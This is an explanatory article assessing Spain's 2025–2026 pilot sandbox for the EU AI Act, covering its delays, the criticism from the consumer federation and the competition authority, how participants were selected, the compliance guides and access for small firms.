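# Criticism and assessments of Spain's pilot AI regulatory sandbox

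## What was the Spanish sandbox, and what was it supposed to do?

From April 2025 to June 2026, the Spanish government ran a pilot, which officials called a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and research bodies adapted artificial intelligence systems to the European Union's new AI law before its main obligations applied to them. Twelve systems entered and eleven finished. The twelve included a credit-scoring tool, a facial-recognition surveillance system and a telephone assistant that calls patients. Spain and the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the plan in June 2022, nearly three years before testing began.

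### The law the firms were preparing for

The law is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in June 2024. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some systems count as high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that an outside body must already check before sale. Others count because they are used for tasks such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers, identifying people by their faces or sorting emergency calls.

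Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and protect the system against errors and attacks. Before sale, it must also show that it has met these requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. The provider may carry out this assessment itself for some systems, but an independent body has to do it for others.

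The Act is worded generally and leaves details, such as how much testing for bias is enough or how detailed a log must be, to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and the law presumes that a system built to them meets the corresponding requirements. They were still awaiting approval in December 2025, as the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) acknowledged in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). A firm that wanted to comply early therefore had to work out much of the detail for itself, and the pilot offered help with that.

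### A sandbox that waived no rules

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which selected firms develop or test a product under a public authority's supervision. The Barcelona law professor Juli Ponce Solé distinguishes two kinds in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España* (2026). In one kind, the authority exempts a firm from particular rules, or suspends them, so that the firm can try something the law would otherwise obstruct. Spain's sandbox for financial technology, created in 2020, seems to allow this. In the other kind, every rule stays in force and the firm gets tailored advice on how to comply.

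The AI pilot only gave advice. Under the November 2023 decree that established it, published in Spain's official gazette as BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), participants remained subject to data protection law and the rules of their own sector. A medical device, for example, still needed its ordinary conformity assessment. There was also little to relax, since the high-risk duties in the AI Act as adopted were not due to apply until August 2026. Ponce Solé describes the pilot as simply a way for the administration to help the chosen companies adjust and to see early where the Act would cause difficulty. He adds that the pilot does not meet the requirements of Article 57, which governs national AI sandboxes under the Act, because the decree came first, though he expects the pilot and the Article 57 sandboxes to work in much the same way.

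Regulators also have a reason to want such a programme, because companies usually know their technology better than the officials who supervise them, and months of close contact let the officials catch up. Ponce Solé and others call this regulatory learning, in which an authority finds out from a trial how its rules work and how to improve them.

### Aims, money and organisation

The government wanted more from the pilot than a dozen compliant products. Under the decree, the experience was to yield a report of good practices and a set of technical guides, which Spain could pass to the Commission for European guidance and to the standards bodies for their work. On its page for applicants, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation listed further aims. It wanted to

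- clarify the Act's requirements and pass on know-how to firms, with small and medium-sized companies and start-ups first in mind;
- build up supervisory skills that AESIA could reuse;
- assess the Act's effects in a controlled setting, and influence the EU's implementing rules and standards;
- make Spain a reference for responsible AI in Europe and beyond.

Progress on one of these aims is weak evidence of progress on another. Sixteen non-binding guides came out in December 2025, but their publication does not show that supervisors learned anything or that EU policymakers took notice.

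The sandbox had a budget of about €4.3 million from EU recovery funds, provided through Spain's national recovery plan, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation in *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). That is roughly €360,000 for each system admitted, but the help itself may have cost less, because the ministry gave no breakdown and some of the money presumably went to the guides. Participants paid nothing to enter and received no payment, so they covered their own staff costs.

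The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the ministry, ran the pilot. It issued the call, scored the applications and provided the training and consultancy. The Commission collaborated on the project, and its AI Office spoke at the closing event. SEDIA also appointed outside experts from universities, professional bodies and business to answer participants' technical questions. It published their appointment on 10 June 2025, about two months after the start. AESIA's role was to examine participants' documents and take part in simulated conformity assessments. Other supervisors also took part, including the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency, as Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported in *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025).

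### From application to diploma

To apply, a provider had to be established in Spain or linked to a company there, and had to hold the intellectual property rights in its system. The system had to be already on the market or close to it. The decree excluded military systems and several practices that the AI Act was going to ban, such as social scoring.

SEDIA scored each application out of 100, using criteria that Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation presented in *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025). Social, business or public-interest impact was worth up to 30 points, innovation 20, and the quality of the technical report 10. The type of organisations taking part was worth up to 25, which favoured small firms. Maturity, explainability and transparency, and fit with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights were worth up to 5 each. An application needed at least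 half the available points for impact, for innovation and overall. There was no minimum for explainability or digital rights, so a system could in principle be admitted with zero points for both.

SEDIA then chose the two best applications in each sector rather than the twelve best overall. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) records the final selection. Shakers, a company that matches freelancers with projects, therefore got in with 53.98 points, while the Galician health service missed out with 67.465 because two other medical systems had scored higher. Made of Genes took the twelfth place with 60.45 because its product falls under the separate EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics (laboratory tests on samples such as blood), and SEDIA wanted that category represented. SEDIA chose no system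 in education, migration and asylum, or law and justice, because the few applicants in those areas had fallen short on points or technical maturity, or had not shown that their system was high-risk.

The entrants covered seven areas, or six by AESIA's count, which includes in vitro diagnostics under medical devices. The descriptions below follow *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

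| Area | Company or body | Purpose of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores people's credit and default risk from bank transactions |
| Essential services | Galician ICT research centre (FCITICG) | Processes transcripts of calls to Galicia's 112 emergency line |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Identifies people in crowds by facial recognition |
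| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants for vacancies on the InfoJobs site |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with company projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents and anomalies in transport infrastructure |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in remote management of the electricity grid |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about standard operating instructions, using Google's Gemini |
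| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps treat and prevent sleep problems with data from wearable sensors |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated telephone calls |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic diseases from clinical and genetic data |

SEDIA planned a twelve- to thirteen-month programme for participants. It began with training on each of the draft guides, by video or in person, and master classes by the expert advisers. SEDIA and the provider then compared the provider's system with the Act's requirements and listed where it fell short. The provider used that list to draw up an adaptation plan, with measures, staff, a timetable and weekly targets, and committed to carrying it out.

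The adaptation took place in the provider's own technical environment, and SEDIA expected it to last about six months. The expert advisers were available throughout, and the provider was to run tests with users during this period. Next, the provider assessed itself against each guide, signed a declaration of compliance and submitted its technical documentation for AESIA and SEDIA to examine. This stage included the simulated conformity assessment. According to AESIA, participants checked governance, such as human oversight and data traceability, and technical performance, including error rates, robustness and demographic bias. The last task was to write a plan for monitoring the system once it was on the market. Participants who completed every step were to receive a certificate and an evaluation report on their participation.

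Neither the self-assessment nor the declaration had any legal effect outside the pilot. The ministry told applicants that taking part did not mean a system had passed a conformity assessment under European rules. A diploma from the pilot is therefore stronger evidence that a provider went through the process than that its product is safe.

The case of Tucuvi, a Spanish health technology start-up, shows how much of this an outsider can follow. Tucuvi entered the sandbox with Tucuvi Health Manager, medical software whose conversational assistant, LOLA, phones patients to monitor their condition. The application scored 69.60, the highest mark among the medical devices, and the ministry still listed Tucuvi as a participant in December 2025. A month later, the BeBeez article *Spain's HealthTech startup Tucuvi raises €17 million to scale LOLA voice AI* (2026) reported the new funding and the company's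 figure of up to 80% automation in nursing follow-up. That figure describes the product's commercial performance, and nothing connects it to the pilot.

Under the sandbox's rules, Tucuvi, like every participant, was supposed to go through the training, identify gaps, adapt its system and assess the result. For a telephone assistant, a check for demographic bias might mean testing whether it misses symptoms more often in older callers or people with strong regional accents. There is no public information on whether Tucuvi ran such a check, what it found or what it changed. Its approval as a medical device would have been a separate process, though the body responsible for that approval could observe the self-assessment.

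Tucuvi may not have finished the pilot. At the closing event on 12 June 2026, the ministry awarded diplomas for eleven systems but did not identify the twelfth or explain its absence. The rules allowed participants to withdraw voluntarily, so the missing participant may have left for ordinary commercial reasons. It may equally have been unable to meet a requirement, which would be among the more useful things for other firms to learn from the pilot.

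### Who has assessed it

Much of the outside comment dates from before the pilot started, when commenters could judge the design, or the risks it ought to cover, but had no results to examine. CECU (2023), a Spanish consumer federation, welcomed the draft decree in its consultation response but complained of the short time allowed for comments. CNMC's *Informe sobre el PRD que establece un entorno controlado de pruebas* (2023) is the competition authority's review of the same draft. In September of that year ORCG (2023), a research group concerned with global catastrophic risks, discussed which AI risks governance should address and how to put the European law into practice, with the coming sandbox in mind.

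In 2026, Ponce Solé published a legal analysis of sandboxes across Spain that covers the AI pilot as one case among several. For the selection of participants, he cites only the provisional list in a government press release, although the ministry had published its final decision online in April 2025. Derechos Digitales (2025), a digital-rights organisation, reviewed AI sandboxes more broadly and found that they largely left out human rights questions. That finding is relevant to Spain's choice of a sandbox, but it does not show what happened to the twelve systems in the pilot.

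Most accounts of how the pilot ran come from people with a stake in it. The ministry and AESIA are the best sources for procedure and dates, but they were also promoting their own programme. Participants had reasons to advertise too. In *AI Sandbox in Spain*, Veridas presents itself as one of the highest-scoring companies selected. Its 78.85 points were the second-highest score of the twelve, but Veridas received them for its application, before any testing.

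No independent evaluation of the pilot's outcomes appears to exist. One would have to compare the systems before and after adaptation, or at least ask the firms what compliance cost them and whether the advice was right. SEDIA promised to keep the information participants supplied permanently confidential, so an outside researcher would need the firms' cooperation.

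## Did the delay and the unfinished AI Act undermine the pilot?

Because the pilot started late, it could no longer serve one of its original purposes, which was to inform the AI Act while the EU was still writing it. The delay also meant that participants worked from a finished law instead of a draft, which addresses much of the 2023 criticism. But other things they needed, above all the technical standards, were still missing when the pilot closed.

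### Thirty months late

Spain and the Commission presented the project in Brussels on 27 June 2022. The Spanish news site esmartcity.es reported that tests would begin that October, with results due in the second half of 2023, during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. Most of the 2023 dates below come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2022 | Spain and the Commission present the pilot |
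| October 2022 | *Promised start of testing* |
| 29 May 2023 | The government publishes a draft decree |
| 3 October 2023 | Pre-registration opens for interested companies and experts |
| Second half of 2023 | *Promised publication of results* |
| 7 November 2023 | The cabinet approves the decree |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| 20 December 2024 | SEDIA opens the call for applications |
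| April 2025 | SEDIA selects twelve systems and the pilot begins |
| December 2025 | AESIA publishes the guides |
| 12 June 2026 | The pilot closes |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes a law postponing the high-risk duties |

The pilot started about 30 months after the promised date and about 34 months after the announcement. Nearly all of the delay occurred before any company was involved. The draft decree took eleven months and its approval another five, and the call for applications came thirteen months after that. The pilot itself took about fourteen months, compared with the planned year or so.

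The thirteen-month gap is hard to reconcile with the government's justification for the decree. According to the text in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023), Spain's official gazette, the decree took effect the day after publication because the sandbox needed to start urgently. A caretaker government approved it, citing the rule that limits such governments to routine business except in urgent cases or for reasons of general interest.

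Officials did not explain the delay when they announced the December 2024 call or the end of the pilot. The digital ministry presented the call as keeping a commitment that the minister had made in October (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024). Its closing announcement, *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2026), does not mention the original dates. The first few months of the delay may be due to the decree's reliance on Article 16 of Spain's start-up law, which dates from 21 December 2022. The legal basis that the government ended up using therefore did not exist in October 2022, though it had existed for two years by the time of the call.

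Public criticism of the delay itself is hard to find. CECU (2023) came closest when it regretted the short consultation on the draft decree. The government had cited urgency, although it had announced the project eleven months earlier. CECU's response is dated May 2023 and the draft came out on 29 May, so the federation seems to have written it within days. The law firm ECIJA's *Nota informativa* (2023), a briefing of 30 May, begins its account with "Finalmente" ("finally"), which at most hints at impatience.

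The clearest loss was influence on the Act. The plan in 2022 was to share the pilot's experience with the Commission and every member state, which could use it in preparing the regulation. On the original timetable, the results would have arrived while Spain was chairing the last negotiations, but by then Spain had only a decree and no participants. The Commission, Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act when the cabinet approved the decree (esmartcity.es, 2023). The EU published the finished law nine months before the first company started work.

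The effect of the delay is difficult to judge. Even if the pilot had run on time, its results would have come near the end of the negotiations and covered a small number of cases, and the negotiators might well have ignored them. Still, the ministry's ambition had narrowed by December 2024, when the call referred to using the guides to influence later European rules and standards.

### CECU's case against testing a draft

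CECU's larger complaint was about which text of the AI Act the government planned to test. There were three versions in May 2023: the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Council's position from late 2022, and amendments that two European Parliament committees had approved on 11 May. CECU objected that the draft decree followed the Council's version almost directly, and that this version lacked protections the committees had added. CECU wanted the pilot to include those protections too, so that it would be closer to whatever the three institutions finally agreed.

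The government kept the Council text as the source for the final decree's requirements and list of high-risk uses. SEDIA was to update the participants' documents if the AI Act negotiations changed something important.

The Council text turned out to be a reasonable guide to these core requirements. The adopted Act has the same seven headings, from risk management to cybersecurity, in Articles 9 to 15. Details changed, but any work a company began on risk management or logging in 2023 would still have been relevant to the final law.

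CECU's more specific objections had mixed fortunes:

- It regretted that the draft left insurance off the high-risk list. The final decree includes life and health insurance, and so does the Act.
- It opposed an exemption for small companies that build credit-scoring systems for their own use, since the risk to a borrower does not depend on the size of the lender. The decree kept the exemption, but the Act does not have it.
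- It wanted every use on the list to count as high-risk, without a further test of whether the system's output mattered to a decision and could cause significant harm. The decree kept that test, and the Act has a comparable exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

CECU also wanted the pilot to require a fundamental-rights impact assessment, a study of whom a system could harm and how. The final decree does not require one, though it does require a report on gender impact. The law later moved in the direction CECU wanted, and Article 27 of the Act now requires such assessments from certain organisations that use high-risk systems. These are mainly public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems. The requirement does not apply to providers, around whom the pilot was designed.

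Even so, SEDIA missed a chance to try out this assessment with both providers and users, since the decree allowed the user of a system to join the pilot alongside its provider. A bank that uses Dedomena's credit-scoring tool would have to make the assessment, and an emergency service that uses the Galician system for 112 calls probably would too.

### Systems that the EU might ban

CECU worried most that Spain would help companies refine products the EU was about to prohibit. The draft's high-risk list included police tools for predicting whether someone will commit a crime and for detecting emotions, both of which the Parliament's committees wanted to ban. The draft excluded law enforcement's use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. As CECU read it, private operators could still take part, and so could systems that identify people from recordings.

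The final decree kept all of this. The AI Act then did only part of what CECU wanted. It bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits. It classifies police emotion detection as high-risk but doesn't ban it. Its ban on live remote biometric identification in public places applies only to law enforcement and has exceptions much like those in the decree.

Judging by the official descriptions, none of the twelve selected systems predicts crime or reads emotions. But BioSurveillance, Herta Security's facial-recognition system for crowds, is close to what CECU had in mind. Whether its use is legal under the Act depends on the customer and the purpose, which the government's description doesn't specify. The ban would cover a police force that ran the system live in a public square, unless an exception applied, but not a stadium operator that used it for its own security.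 The stadium's system would still count as high-risk, and data protection law separately restricts the use of biometric data. The stricter text that CECU supported would also have banned the stadium's use.

The delay did help with the problem of the unfinished Act. The Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, two months before SEDIA chose the participants, so officials could compare each application with settled law. If the pilot had begun in October 2022, they would have had only the Commission's original proposal, because the Council had not yet adopted its position. Participants would have seen the text change at least twice.

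The reply to CECU, that the law was final before the call opened, is correct about the text of the Act but less convincing as a defence of how the government planned the pilot. The provision for updating documents mid-trial shows that officials meant to run the pilot during the negotiations. When pre-registration opened in October 2023, the Act was expected by the end of that year (esmartcity.es, 2023), and the ministry has not officially said that it then delayed the call to wait for the Act.

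The decree had become dated by the time SEDIA used it. It admitted general-purpose AI systems and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) as well as high-risk systems. The competition authority, the CNMC, had questioned this in its *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023), because nearly all the requirements being tested would apply only to high-risk systems. The final Act covered general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and the 2024 call accepted only high-risk systems.

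### No standards, and no EU rules for sandboxes

Even the final Act did not give participants a full set of rules, because the standards on high-risk AI were late. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The others were still in preparation.

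The whole pilot therefore ran without any harmonised standards. Participants instead assessed themselves against SEDIA's guides, and the decree let them use other existing standards. A company that followed a guide cannot be sure that its work will meet the eventual harmonised standard, and only meeting that standard will give it the legal presumption of compliance, so some rework seems likely.

On the other hand, the pilot would have had much less to offer if the standards had been ready. Under the decree, SEDIA was also to work with the standards bodies and share what it learned, which only makes sense while they are still drafting. The closing announcement names no standard that changed as a result, so the case for this benefit relies on what the decree planned.

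The Commission was also late with its detailed rules for setting up and supervising sandboxes. It published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until January 2026 (EPRS, 2026). By then Spain's participants were about eight months into the programme.

### Why the pilot does not count under Article 57

Article 57 of the Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The Spanish pilot does not count as one because its decree came before the Act. Ponce Solé sees little difference in how the two kinds of sandbox work, but in 2023 the CNMC distinguished between their purposes. It described the sandboxes in the draft Act as a means of encouraging innovation and improving the rules, whereas the Spanish one was meant to apply known requirements early.

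A firm that completes an Article 57 sandbox receives an exit report, which supervisors and assessment bodies must take into account in the firm's favour. It also avoids administrative fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The certificate and evaluation report from the Spanish pilot provide neither benefit.

Spain therefore still has to set up a sandbox that counts under the AI Act. The deadline for member states is now 2 August 2027, a year later than in the original Act. AESIA would run the sandbox under the government's AI bill, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI*. The authorities in charge would have to show that they had enough resources and submit annual reports to the EU. The legal scholar Deirdre Ahern warned in 2025 that early pilots might need to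 backtrack, and Spain has had to do so to the extent that it needs a new sandbox. But if Ponce Solé is right about the similarities, most of the working methods should carry over.

The decree's expiry clause also resulted from writing rules before the AI Act was finished. Under the draft, the decree would last 36 months or until the Act entered into force. The CNMC warned that projects might end abruptly, before participants had recovered their investment, and recommended providing some way for them to continue. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the draft wording would have ended the decree more than four months before the call.

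The final decree instead lasts until the Act is "applicable" in Spain, with the same 36-month limit. Ponce Solé finds this somewhat confusing but does not explain why. One difficulty is that the Act applies in stages. If the first stage counted, the decree lapsed in February 2025, before SEDIA had selected any participants. "Applicable" more naturally refers to the general date of application, 2 August 2026, in which case the pilot finished seven weeks before the decree lapsed.

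The 36 months also left too little time for a second group. SEDIA had the power to open further calls, but thirteen months passed before the first one, and selection and testing took another eighteen, leaving about five months at most.

### The guides

The pilot's main output for non-participants was its sixteen non-binding guides. They explain the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, on subjects including risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, says they were released on 16 December 2025.

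Under the decree, participants received preliminary versions of the guides, reported on how well they worked and suggested improvements. SEDIA then revised the guides for publication. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) stated in December that the guides incorporated the pilot's conclusions. Outsiders have little means of checking this because the decree kept the guides confidential until SEDIA chose to release them, so they have no earlier drafts to compare with the published versions. A public list of what changed and why would have been very useful to other companies and the standards bodies.

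The guides appeared about six months before the pilot closed, but the declarations of compliance and simulated conformity assessments were part of its last stage. The guides on those subjects may therefore rest on less experience than the others. The decree also called for a public report with conclusions, good practices and recommendations. The closing announcement mentions the guides and plans for spreading good practices, but not a separate report.

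CECU and the CNMC both commented on the guides in 2023, before they were available. CECU objected that SEDIA "could" publish them whenever it chose but did not have to, although they were one of the pilot's main purposes. The final decree left SEDIA the same freedom, so the objection still applied until the guides were published. The CNMC was concerned that participants might slant the guides in their own favour, and advised that only public authorities should write and supervise them. The drafts and the participants' comments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether participants did this.

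According to GLACIS, AESIA described the guides as living documents that it might amend once the EU had revised the Act. The EU has since revised the Act.

### A deadline that moved

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, partly because of the missing standards. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties had been due to apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The new law also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, so guidance on documentation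 will probably need revising.

This changes the meaning of the government's claim to be ahead. At the closing event, the secretary of state, María González Veracruz, said that the sandbox had "allowed us to get ahead". The claim is fair when Spain is compared with other member states. EPRS judged Spain the most advanced in its 2026 note. At that time, five countries were setting up sandboxes and sixteen had not announced any plans.

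Until the EU postponed the AI Act's duties, most participants faced a short gap between the end of the pilot and the date they had to comply. Eight of the twelve systems appear to be on the list of high-risk uses. Under the old dates, their providers' duties would have begun seven weeks after the pilot closed. Had the pilot kept to the promised 2022 timetable, those providers would have had well over two years. They now have nearly eighteen months, mostly because of the EU's own delay. The other four systems appear to fall under product rules. Their providers would have had nearly fourteen months under the old dates, and the postponement added another year.

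A longer wait also gives the pilot's work more time to go out of date, as standards come out and AESIA revises its guides. How serious this is depends on whether the requirements change. The law scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had mainly gained time. Raposo criticizes this because, in Raposo's view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. It would help the eleven teams that finished the pilot, though, since most of what they prepared for would still be the law.

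## Did it reach small firms and start-ups?

At most nine of the twelve participants were small or medium-sized companies (SMEs). Any wider benefit to small firms has to come from the published guides, and the ministry gave no figures on their use when it closed the pilot.

When the call opened, esmartcity.es (2025) reported that organisations of any size could apply, but that the aim was to help SMEs and start-ups in particular, because they usually find it hardest to afford to bring a high-risk system to market.

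### Who applied and who got in

SEDIA received 44 applications for what became 12 places. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) lists the 41 organisations that applied. Herta Security entered two different systems, while Quanta of Meaning and Tinámica each entered the same system twice. SEDIA dropped the two duplicates and an application from the National Institute of Public Administration, which did not count as a provider.

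| Stage | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | By 30 January 2025 | 44 |
| Applications sent back for corrections | 7 February 2025 | 22 |
| Applications accepted for assessment | 6 March 2025 | 41 |
| Systems selected | April 2025 | 12 |
| Systems that completed the pilot | June 2026 | 11 |

SEDIA therefore admitted 27% of all applications, or 29% of those it assessed.

The official figures on company size are confusing. In one version of its closing announcement, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation attributed the 44 applications to 18 SMEs, 6 start-ups and a French company. That makes 25 organisations, 16 fewer than on the list of applicants. The missing 16 presumably include the list's eight public bodies, foundations and other non-profits and its three obviously large companies (Airbus, Adevinta and Banco de Sabadell), but that leaves five companies unaccounted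 for.

Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation had used the same numbers in April 2025, when it expected "up to" 18 SMEs and 6 start-ups, including a French entity, at the pilot's first meeting. Most likely, someone reused those figures in 2026 and mistakenly applied them to the applications. Even the April figures are puzzling, since SEDIA had selected only twelve systems, but the ministry may have counted partner organisations, which applicants could name. A second version of the ministry's closing announcement omits the count.

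The twelve participants are easier to classify, though not completely. The EU defines an SME as a firm with fewer than 250 staff, generally including those of a parent company, and with turnover or assets below a set ceiling. Airbus Operations is clearly too big. So is Adevinta Jobs, which runs the InfoJobs site and belonged to an international classified-advertising group when it applied. The Galician ICT research centre is a foundation.

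The other nine are specialist technology companies: Bit&Brain, Dedomena, Herta Security, Imotion Analytics, Loradix, Made of Genes, Shakers, Tucuvi and Veridas. Most or all of them are probably SMEs, but the ministry's announcement of the selection gives no staff numbers or turnover. Made of Genes's legal name indicates that it has a single shareholder, and if that shareholder is a large company, the firm would not qualify as an SME.

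Large companies did not obviously crowd out small ones. Airbus was the only participant in machinery, where SEDIA could have taken two, so it probably did not displace a smaller firm. Sabadell, one of Spain's biggest banks, applied with a model for predicting financial vulnerability and was turned down, while the far smaller Dedomena was accepted with its credit-scoring tool. Employment fits this pattern less well, because InfoJobs got months of free advice on ranking job applicants, while Tinámica, which had proposed a tool for screening CVs, got none.

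### What stood in the way of small applicants

Applicants had little time. The call opened on 23 December 2024 with a deadline of 23 January, and the information day was on 9 January. On 20 January, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) extended the deadline to 30 January. This gave applicants 38 days, including Christmas, New Year and Epiphany. Companies that had followed the project since pre-registration opened in October 2023 knew a call was coming, but a start-up that first heard of it in January would have had to apply quickly.

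Half the applications had missing or defective documents. On 7 February, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) listed these 22 applications and allowed ten working days for corrections. In 18 cases the problem included the technical report, the main document describing the system. Four health applicants, including Made of Genes, also had to obtain a favourable report from the national authority for their sector.

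Still, size does not seem to have made much difference here. Airbus and Adevinta each had four documents to fix, while Tucuvi and Dedomena had one each. Nine of the twelve eventual participants were on the list, and no application failed because of uncorrected paperwork. Of the 22, 21 went on to assessment, and the other was one of the duplicates. These records cover only firms that applied, so they leave out any company that looked at the forms and gave up.

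The requirement that systems be on or near the market shut out the youngest start-ups. The requirement is reasonable because a company can't document or test a product that barely exists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also considers sandboxes most useful for technology that is nearly ready. But many start-ups make basic design choices, such as which data to collect, well before that point, and these are expensive to reverse.

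Participants also had to commit to answering SEDIA's requests and cooperating throughout the process without payment, according to *Convocatoria Sandbox IA*, SEDIA's slides for the information day. If the pilot took half of one employee's time for a year, it would use 5% of a ten-person company's labour but a negligible share of Airbus's.

### The competition authority's objections

The CNMC worried in 2023 about the companies that would be left out, because it considered admission itself a competitive advantage. It expected participants to have more technically and legally mature products when the Act took effect, and a certificate to show customers. It also noted that taking part was voluntary and cost money, so companies that joined must have expected to gain something. The CNMC wanted objective admission criteria and enough places for all, or nearly all, the firms that wanted to take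 part.

The pilot clearly fell short on places, with 12 for 41 organisations, but it did better on selection criteria. The CNMC had found the draft's criteria, including the degree of innovation and public interest, too discretionary, and had complained that none had a stated weight. SEDIA's points system supplied the missing weights, although officials still had to judge how innovative a product was.

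The CNMC's advice went against the aim of favouring small firms. The draft decree allowed later calls to favour providers based on their number of employees, and it gave credit for the participation of public bodies. The CNMC objected to both because it thought the government should stay neutral between competitors unless it could justify a preference, but SEDIA's scoring still favoured small firms.

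The AI Act also departs from the CNMC's position on firm size. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act gives SMEs and start-ups priority access to the sandboxes it requires, and that authorities must "keep up with the demand for participation". A second Spanish sandbox that again took about a quarter of applicants would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

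The CNMC was also concerned that participants would learn things their competitors could not. It asked the authorities to publish what they learned from the tests in detail and in good time. In its impact assessment, the government had dismissed any significant effect on competition, reasoning that few firms would take part and everyone would have the results before the Act applied.

The government's argument has held up fairly well. Participants had the draft guides about eight months before the public did, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. Companies outside the pilot will have had the guides for nearly two years when the first of these duties apply in December 2027. But they have not had their own products examined, and that examination may have been the most valuable part of the pilot for a small company without a compliance department.

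### Did the pilot offer firms enough?

Ahern worries that AI sandboxes may offer providers so little that they stay away, which is the opposite of the CNMC's concern. The argument is about the sandboxes required by Article 57, but most of it can be checked against the Spanish pilot.

- Firms get no relief from the law. This was true of the pilot, which the CNMC described as the reverse of an exemption, because participants submitted to requirements that were not yet in force.
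- They leave without a presumption that their system complies. This was also true of the pilot. But Ahern expects harmonised standards to be the more attractive route, and none existed while the pilot was running.
- They may have to reveal algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors. Participants did have to hand over technical documentation. SEDIA promised permanent confidentiality, which Ahern cites as an attempt to reassure them.
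- They can still be liable for damages if a test harms someone. The decree left other laws in force, so this presumably applied in Spain too. Ahern suggests requiring participants to take out insurance.

Ahern adds that some firms may not want regulators to see how far they are from complying. Firms in the pilot risked less under the AI Act, because its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. But data protection law did apply, and the data protection agency was one of the supervisors, so a company with doubts about how it had collected its training data had good reason not to apply for a place.

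The pilot filled its places despite the deterrents Ahern identified, with nearly four applications for each place. This is reasonable evidence that a small, free sandbox can attract enough firms, but much weaker evidence that a permanent one can. Despite the appeal of being the first in the EU, the pilot attracted only 41 organisations from the whole country and found no suitable candidates in education, migration or justice. Companies will also have another way to comply once the standards are available.

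Large companies may lose interest first. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence from advisers that well-resourced firms feel they can rely on legal advice and conformity assessment, and see a sandbox as a delay. Start-ups have fewer alternatives, because applying technical standards takes expertise and testing that they may struggle to afford. The Spanish list fits this pattern, as it includes only three obviously large companies, but a programme advertised mainly to SMEs would attract mostly small firms anyway.

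Justo Hidalgo, director of AI at Adigital, a Spanish association of digital businesses, wants sandboxes to become permanent. *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* (Hidalgo, 2026) argues for a stable, common system that would help complex technologies reach the market and let institutions learn from supervision. The system would improve the support companies get and leave the rules as they are. On this view, the lack of exemptions, which is first among Ahern's deterrents, is not a defect.

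A permanent system would also let start-ups apply when their products were ready, instead of having to meet a single call in January 2025. The AI bill that the Spanish government approved on 26 May 2026 would let supervisory authorities create additional sandboxes for the sectors they oversee, and AESIA plans new calls under it. This should create more places, but small companies could also have to deal with more offices. Ahern expects firms to prefer a single point of contact to a range of sectoral regulators.

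The participants can best judge whether the effort was worthwhile, but the closing announcement quotes only the secretary of state. It would help to know how many hours each firm spent and what it would otherwise have paid a consultant. The organisations behind the 29 applications that SEDIA assessed and turned down could provide a comparison, since they had to prepare without individual help.

### What the guides would have to achieve

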